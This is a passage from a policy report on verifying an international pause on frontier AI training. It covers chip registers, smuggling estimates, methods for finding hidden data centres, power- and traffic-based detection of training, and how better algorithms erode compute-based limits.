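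The research group Epoch AI (2026) already keeps open databases of chip sales, compiled from company reports, and of chip imports, compiled from customs and production data. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. These totals appear to be in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that one newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s.

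Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones. Governments could demand the sellers' records and should do better at identifying both owners and locations, but they would also make mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips from the rest, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The error had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than a cheat would need in total.

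### What smuggling shows about missing chips

Smuggling is the best real-world test of how many chips escape the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000. To estimate the rest, the analysts assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold, was somewhat higher.

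The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could take at most about 4% of the world's AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's percentage is a share of the total stock of chips, not of one year's production, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but CNAS's upper bound no longer looks extreme.

Comparing independent records can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established where the other 50,000 went, but a chip census would immediately reveal the discrepancy.

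Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* plays down the strategic importance of smuggling because it seems unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the American giants. A cheat would need fewer chips during a pause, because everyone else would have stopped training and it would only have to surpass existing models. A few hundred thousand chips might be enough.

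### Checking that chips are where their owners say

Once owners have declared their chips, somebody has to check the declarations. Avellar and Grunewald chose ten methods that they thought the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge of export controls, could use within about a year. Eight concern the chips' location and ownership, and two concern what customers do with them. The two rated how hard the methods are to evade, relying on judgement rather than tests. A rating of "high" means that even a well-resourced group with ties to a state would find the method difficult to evade.

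| Method | What it involves | Already in use? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Similar methods are | Low |
| On-site inspections | Checking serial numbers in the data centre | Yes | High |
| Remote video inspections | Watching through secure fixed cameras | Similar methods are | Medium |
| Video walkthroughs | Directing staff who carry a camera through the building | Similar methods are | Medium |
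| Random return requests | Calling in chips chosen by serial number | No | High |
| Delay-based location checks | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | No | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looking for hidden owners behind a buyer | Yes | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Confirming that sellers really made those checks | Similar methods are | Medium |

Even a physical inspection can fail if the servers are replicas. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines run. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a replica cannot do.

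Random return requests are the cheapest of the stronger methods. Officials pick serial numbers at random from the register, and the owners have a day or two to deliver those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office. If 1% of an owner's registered chips have disappeared, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many chips the owner has. If 5% have disappeared, about 60 requests give the same chance. The requests would disrupt owners very little, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year.

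The delay-based check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply, and the round-trip time gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away by optical fibre. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. An owner can interfere with the timing, and the method cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, such as one in a warehouse or on a ship. But inspectors have a reason to visit if a registered chip stops replying.

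These methods were developed to counter smuggling, with one government checking what happens to its exports. Under a pause, most of the chips would be in the United States and China. No American regulation can make a Chinese ministry send a chip to an embassy, so a treaty would have to require this, and American companies would have to accept the same requests from Chinese officials. All the location checks also depend on a register, so officials can use them to discover that a registered chip is missing, but not to call in a chip that was never registered.

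### How large a violation has to be

A chip about as fast as an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP a second. If a training run uses 40% of this capacity on average, 100,000 such chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 150 days (about 13 million seconds). The number of chips and the length of the run match Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's chips were probably faster. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one draft treaty, needs only 1,000 of the same chips for 29 days.

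A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer. The table combines this trade-off between chips and time with the physical descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU*, which show how much harder a fleet is to recognise as it shrinks.

| Chips | Power | What an observer would see | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 400 years |
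| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd for the size of the building | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

Fithian's argument from scale is strong in the last column. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need four years to repeat a run of Astra's size, and would only have matched the models everyone else was already using. The argument fails in the 10^24 column, because a fleet that could fit in an ordinary commercial building would finish in a month. The Berkeley-led group does not claim that it holds there, since its proposal targets only models well beyond the current frontier.

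The same figures can be used to work out how complete a census has to be. If a violation takes 300,000 H100-equivalents, as a run well beyond Astra might, a census of 20 million can miss 1.5% before a cheat could have enough. If it takes 10,000, the census can miss only 0.05%, and if it takes 1,000, only one chip in 20,000. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan tracks 98.5% of chips, which also leaves 1.5% untracked, and assumes about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible.

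These percentages are stricter than necessary in one way, because missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners who don't know of each other. Someone would have to collect them, and chips are easier to catch in transit. But the stock of chips is growing fast. If it grew tenfold in two years, as the forecasts that Barnett and colleagues cite suggest, the missing 1.5% would come to 3 million H100-equivalents. An early census could therefore tolerate a larger percentage error than a late one.

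A cheat might also try to link chips in many places instead of gathering them in one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a register covering most of the world's compute is hard to evade this way, because training becomes less efficient and takes more chips in total. It also warns that newer methods let old and new chips work together, so an owner with no hidden data centre could still add unregistered chips to a declared training run and push it over the permitted size without the regulator noticing.

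Phones and home computers probably don't need to be counted. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. The essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to organise in secret.

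Agreements that restrict more than large training runs need a much more complete count of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on certain kinds of AI research, where a cheater might run the banned experiments on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large, declared training run. Some of these experiments need so few chips that inspectors could be confident of compliance only if they monitored nearly every cluster that could run them.

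### Where detection breaks down

Any chips missing from the register have to be found some other way. Avellar and Grunewald recall that in the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, suspect that plans for AI agreements also pay too little attention to what is undeclared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, they divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping registered data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to those centres, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. If all three succeed, every group of chips large enough for a violation is under control.

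They then sort the measures in eight published proposals under these jobs. Four of the proposals are plans for an agreement: PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other four mainly describe verification methods. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include satellite surveillance. But *Building the Pause Button* and *Keep the Future Human* contain no method for finding hidden chips. Only the draft treaty would gather chips into monitored facilities, the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten rely on to control registered chips.

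The four plans also differ on what counts as a violation, with upper limits on a training run ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the speeds assumed above, 100,000 chips would take 289 days to reach the highest limit and seven hours to reach the lowest. A search for hidden chips that is good enough to enforce Aguirre's plan, which sets the limit at 10^27, could be useless for enforcing the draft treaty.

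In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, officials can always, as a last resort, cut the power to data centres that hold registered chips or stop production of new ones. Neither measure works on a facility that nobody has found, so Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the facility size at which each detection method stops working.

Satellites work well for finding hidden facilities with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size draws 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on far larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling looks like that of a supermarket or hospital, and at 100 it has no distinctive features. Aircraft give a sharper picture of the same exterior, but a state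 can refuse them entry to its airspace.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate the paper cites, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but so do many shops, warehouses and telephone exchanges. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, so electricity use alone isn't enough to identify an AI facility. A state could also generate the power on site. Vibration sensors can confirm a suspicion about a particular site, even an underground one, but they have to be nearby.

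All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected if someone tried to hide it, although this would be difficult at the upper end. They use the ownership data to set a rough ceiling on how much could be hidden. Much of the 4.5 million without a named owner could probably be traced with more work, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. This is a weak guarantee, because a million is several times what the Berkeley-led group thinks a serious violation would take.

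The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it comes from one open-source project, in which a computer program classified satellite images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of these. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They do not discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

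Encouragingly for a pause, they argue that governments that really control new chips would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock couldn't grow afterwards. But it would also shrink slowly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet with a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, fewer than 5% of hidden chips would fail in ten years, though old chips might fail more often. Any chips the first search missed would therefore remain a risk for most of the pause.

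### Could a state hide a data centre under the sea?

Underwater data centres already exist, and they might appeal to a state hiding chips because they have no visible buildings and the sea cools them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It relies on published specifications and rough calculations, without field tests.

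Existing underwater data centers are far smaller than a frontier-scale cluster. Microsoft kept 864 servers, drawing 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan with about 400 servers each. A frontier-scale cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. At 2 megawatts per capsule, it would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares.

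Undersea cables already carry far more power than a cluster on the seabed would need, but repairs would be an obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can handle some of them, but others require a technician to unplug and clean a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, at great cost and with long delays. Microsoft's undersea servers failed at only an eighth of the rate usual on land, but they were ordinary servers, and the sealed atmosphere that protected them does little for the optical links that cause much of the trouble in AI clusters.

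Teague and colleagues then considered how others might detect such a cluster:

- **Heat.** In most open coastal water the warming at the surface would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites would have a chance only in calm or very shallow water, where the surface might warm by 0.7 °C or more.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, which a sensor could pick up from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. That usually means placing it inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need sonar images to confirm what they had heard.
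- **Satellite images.** Neither cameras nor radar can see a working cluster 30 metres down, but both can watch the shipyards and ships that install it. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the capsules, and only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cables.

The best chance of detection is therefore during construction, and after that during maintenance, when ships would have to keep returning to the same spot. A cluster finished before the agreement began would be much harder to find. The paper concludes that a hidden underwater cluster is possible but unlikely, because a cheating state could more easily build underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building.

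They offer little evidence for that comparison, since they did not study land-based sites in the same detail. It is still plausible, because technicians and spare parts can reach a factory every day without attracting attention. Inspectors looking for 100,000 hidden chips would do better to start with industrial sites that use more electricity than their production requires, and with the people who work there. A site hiding only 1,000 chips would use little excess electricity and have few employees who might talk.

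## Checking what declared chips are doing

A chip census shows inspectors where chips are but not what they are calculating. Suppose the operator of a Chinese data centre declares 100,000 chips and says they are used only to answer users' questions. American inspectors want proof that nobody is training a model there, and the operator wants to provide it without revealing the model's weights, its code or what users typed. An American operator would face the same demand from Chinese inspectors.

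### Accounting for chip time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting, which doesn't require inspectors to understand everything a chip does. The operator declares what its chips did and for how long, and inspectors confirm as much of the declaration as they can. The operator must then show that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

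Inspectors can leave only a small share of chip time unconfirmed. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, using 100,000 chips for 150 days, takes 15 million chip-days. A country with 10 million declared chips has 3.65 billion chip-days a year, so inspectors would have to confirm 99.6% of them to rule out one such run, or 98.8% to rule out a run three times as large. They could confirm less if the unconfirmed time were scattered over sites that could not work together. Even an honest operator's declared total may not match the computation its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25.

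*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm: the declared work happened as declared, it complied with the rules, the known data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden data centres. Weak evidence for any one of these claims weakens the whole scheme.

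Scher and Thiergart's review, dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025, rates how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop. They assume the violator is a state willing to spend billions, and want mechanisms that make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The table gives their ratings for the main ways of checking known chips. The ratings are rough judgements, made before the experiments of 2026.

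| Method | What inspectors check | What the operator reveals | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connections between chips | Cables, network equipment and camera footage | The layout of the data centre, but no code | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip utilisation | How close the chips come to their top speed | Activity levels, but no code | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Signatures of permitted work | Whether power use and traffic match earlier recordings | Code, but only while inspectors make the recordings | High | Under 2 years |
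| Registry of training records | Whether the records would allow someone to repeat the run | Data, settings and saved weights, in encrypted form | High | Under 1 year |
| Recomputing samples | Whether sampled work gives the declared result | The same records, inside a trusted data centre | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Compute accounting | Whether confirmed work fills the available time | Depends on the methods it combines | Medium | Under 1 year |
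| Secure processor beside or on the chip | Memory contents, operations or links to other chips | Potentially everything, but only to the processor | Medium | 2 to 5 years |
| Emergency shutdown | Whether the chips draw power | Almost nothing | High | Under 1 year |

### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links, but the links between pods would be too slow for training, which needs far more communication between chips than inference does. Inspectors would check the network equipment and then use cameras to watch for changes. They would not need to see any code, and operators could keep their existing chips.

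*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for monitoring traffic, uses figures of 2,000 tokens a second for each chip and 200 bytes for each token sent. With these figures, a pod of 128 chips would need to send about 51 megabytes a second. One full set of weight updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, which would take about 11 hours to send at that rate. A normal training step, including this exchange, takes about a second.

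Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if states need verification soon, but they warn that it could stop working as researchers find ways to train models over slower links. Strict limits would also prevent a pod from serving images or video, and they would not restrict the inference part of reinforcement learning, which mostly produces text.

### Recognising training from its power use

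When thousands of chips train a model, they calculate at high power, then use about 30% less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second. Chips serving many users have no such regular cycle, because requests start and finish at different times. Even on a single chip, training looks different from inference, because power use dips briefly when the chip updates the weights.

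Four studies in 2026 tested whether inspectors could use such patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and clock speed. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip or reveal code, weights or data, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 open models, and while it did 25 other kinds of work.

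Both of these teams trained a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested the signature method from Scher and Thiergart's table, in which software learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. The fourth study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured power at the supply to the whole facility rather than at the chip and looked for the one-second beat.

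An operator can try to disguise training by changing its rhythm or mixing it with permitted work, but this usually slows the training or reduces how much the model learns.

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings built into the chip, once a second | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Found 43% in the hardest case |
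| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current sensor, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Found at least 99% for three disguises and 48 to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current sensor, about 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | Found at least 99.9% of five-second samples | Found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Facility meter, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated data | Found at least 96% in five-minute observations | Found 87% of runs within a day for the most effective disguise |

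These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected. They had suggested that slowing training by about 20% might be enough to disguise it as inference. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69% and mostly failed. The most effective disguise against the facility meter required 93% more computing to train a small model equally well. These penalties would inconvenience a state with billions to spend, but they are far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

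False alarms are a bigger problem for sensors on individual chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that still no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and served users for only about half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms in that half hour, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six an hour. A large training run would presumably set off thousands of monitors together, so inspectors could look for clusters of alarms, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

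A facility meter with a 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute observation would raise about three false alarms a day for the whole data centre. Inspectors could handle that, and the study's day-long test is stricter, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. But the meter detects a regular cycle, and some permitted work, such as servers that only process prompts, can also produce one. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect their cycles too, and inspectors would have to work out which run they were seeing.

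The evidence is also narrow. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings, and they transferred poorly even though both studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design. One classifier flagged all the permitted prompt processing as training, and the other completely missed one of the hidden runs. The facility study relied on simulations because real measurements at that scale are proprietary.

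Signatures avoid transferring a classifier, but they depend on good recordings of permitted work. When the recordings left out prompt processing, Kimpson's monitor flagged all of it. With another incomplete set of recordings, the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 hidden episodes. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly check that the monitor reacts to training they arrange themselves. A company that serves many models would also have to record each kind of work, and record it again when it changed.

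### Why a power meter cannot measure how much work was done

To verify a pause on all frontier training, inspectors need to recognise what kind of work the chips are doing. If the agreement instead limits the size of training runs, they also need to know how much work the chips are doing. A power meter is of little help in measuring this, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that Nvidia A100 chips use for each arithmetic operation. For one common number format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending partly on the numbers being multiplied. The lowest figure they measured in any format was 0.51 trillionths.

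An inspector who sees only the total energy has to allow for the whole range. The range spans 1.09, which is enough energy for about two of the operations that use the least energy. The chip also needs time to perform any extra operations, and its background power varies. Taking all this into account, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they express capacity in the declared number format, and the chip calculates faster in some others. This is an upper limit, but in an experiment they fitted in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

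If inspectors reran the declared work on their own chips to measure its energy use, the upper limit would fall to 34%. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power, it would fall to 5.9%. But rerunning the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which they can't yet observe reliably. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%.

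### Keeping fingerprints of the traffic

A rival could also monitor what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every external connection to compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can turn back into the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared model produced it.

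The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

Rivals would normally struggle to agree on a device they both trust, so this design uses optical splitters to send each side a copy of the signals. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far, they have only a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits a second.

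The device is meant to stop the results of training from leaving the building. Even if it works, it would not detect the training itself, and some results might still get out. A cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second in its answers to users, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Most of this leakage is possible because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so any check leaves some uncertainty. The gap would close if operators could make their models' answers exactly repeatable, and some developers have already made progress on this.

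### Recomputing samples of the work

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating part of it. For training, the operator keeps a record of the data, the settings, the random numbers, and the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a few intervals, rerun the training from the saved weights, and check whether they get the next saved weights. This takes far less computing than the original run. For inference, they run a recorded prompt and answer through the declared model and compare the results.

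Several research groups are working on versions of this idea for companies and their customers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the provider divides the calculation into blocks and records a hash of each block's inputs and outputs. The customer then recomputes selected blocks in secure hardware. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, caution that some of these comparisons show only that an answer is consistent with the model, not that the model produced it.

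The records include some of an operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose recomputing the samples in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. No such data centre exists yet. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for one, because they let an operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), these proofs don't depend on trust in any hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Recomputing samples takes much less, but gives only statistical confidence.

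With either method, inspectors can confirm that a chip did the declared work but not that it did nothing else. They would have to add connection limits or power meters to cover the rest of the chip's time.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could read the code that the chips are running. This requires no new technology, but the operator has to reveal the code, which most of the other methods are designed to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the risk with neutral inspectors, or with inspectors who live at the data centre and have little contact with their home country. Even then, the inspectors could struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running.

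Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector who can walk through the building, check the cables and interview engineers needs fewer sophisticated sensors. If a pause began within a year, most verification would probably have to work this way, and governments would have to decide how many secrets to risk exposing.

Baker and colleagues add three ways of learning from people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All three have precedents and need little preparation, and intelligence agencies may not need the other side's consent. How well these methods work depends largely on how many people would have to know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

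### Secure hardware on or beside the chip

A chip that could reliably report its own activity would make many of these methods unnecessary. Recent Nvidia chips include a feature called confidential computing, which can run code that both sides have reviewed without revealing either side's data to the other. This feature might protect a company's secrets from a cloud provider, but probably not from a determined state with physical access to the chip.

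Scher and Thiergart place more hope in a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Engineers would put a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or require a licence that a regulator renews regularly. Secret information would stay inside the enclosure. One version could be added to existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test it in under two years. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years, and replacing the old chips would take longer.

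Each side would need to be confident that the other had not built a secret weakness into the processor or the enclosure. Baker and colleagues consider security features within the chip the most informative option, but list unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers among its disadvantages.

Experts are extremely divided on whether hardware that rival states could rely on can be built, and how soon. The most optimistic estimate in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale. The most pessimistic is that it is totally impossible.

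### Proposals for a complete system

Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six layers of verification: features within the chip, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they concluded that each layer could eventually verify compliance largely independently of the others. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance, and the three that rely on people would have an 88% chance alone. The real figure would be lower because whistleblowing and interviews depend on the loyalty of the same staff.

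The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues say operators could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress on problems such as designing the sensors and building small trusted data centres. They also consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Cheating that needed much less computing could go undetected within the margin of error.

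A brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes starting with simpler measures. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before giving access. The Board considers this technically feasible. These checks would reveal undeclared runs by ordinary customers, but they offer much less assurance when the developer owns the data centre or the government is under suspicion. For those cases, the brief discusses tamper-detecting power meters, monitors on the links between chips, and neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Baker and Scher both took part in the expert roundtable behind the brief, so its similarity to their reports is not independent confirmation.

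Also in June 2025, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It would prevent forbidden training as well as detect it. Chips would stop at a set number of operations, work only with a current licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Governments would also track chips and their buyers, and restrict production and exports. They compare the system to taxation, in which the law sets the rates, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. An expert panel would adjust the FLOP threshold as algorithms improved, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of training.

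Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms already exist, but they took most of them from Scher and Thiergart, who found that the vast majority of verification approaches would need years of development. A simple cap on operations would also limit inference, so a chip that served users for long enough would stop unless it could distinguish inference from training or a regulator renewed its allowance.

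### Switching chips off

If states trust none of these methods, they can switch the chips off as a last resort. To confirm that the chips are off, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors measure the power supply, check for backup generators, and perhaps use thermal cameras. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the operator's models and would not have to distinguish training from inference.

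A shutdown would stop all inference on the chips. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, a cluster of 200,000 chips can produce about 35 trillion tokens a day. Hospitals, companies and government offices that relied on this output would have to manage without it. Other computers in the same building might lose power too, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips separate from computers that do other important work. They regard a shutdown as a measure for emergencies or transitions.

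But a state might not have to switch off all its chips. Time when a chip has no power counts as confirmed in compute accounting. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of a country's 10 million chips, leaving 500,000 unexplained. The country could switch off 400,000 of those, which would reduce the unexplained number to 100,000 and leave 96% of its chips running. It could also choose which secrets to protect, for example by opening commercial data centres to inspectors and switching off a military one. Inspectors would have to stay for as long as the switched-off chips were there, because an operator could restart the chips as soon as the power came back.

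## Better algorithms and the limits of controlling chips

Registers, inspections and power meters can hold back AI only while training a dangerous model takes many chips. Better algorithms reduce that number every year, and a pause on training would not by itself stop people from inventing them. If a capability takes C0 FLOP of training today and algorithmic efficiency improves k-fold a year, the same capability will take C0 / k^t after t years. Over ten years, the requirement falls about 58-fold if k is 1.5 and about 59,000-fold if k is 3.

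The table applies this to a violation that would take 300,000 H100-equivalents today, in line with the Berkeley-led group's estimate for a training run well beyond GPT-6 Astra. The last column shows how long it takes until 10,000 chips are enough for the same violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site with roughly that many chips to be the smallest that satellites can find.

| Improvement per year | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
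|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 89,000 | 40,000 | 5,200 | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 1,200 | 5 | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | 300 | 3 | Less than 1 | 1.5 years |

The violation would need more than 10,000 chips throughout the ten-year pause that the Berkeley-led group proposes only if efficiency improved by no more than about 40% a year.

A legal limit in FLOP erodes in the same way. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and k were 3, within six years developers could legally train a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, about the size of Astra's run. If k were 1.5, it would take 15 years.

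### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers usually estimate k from models companies have released. Some pick a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Others fit a statistical model relating compute, date and performance. Both methods have too little data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy.

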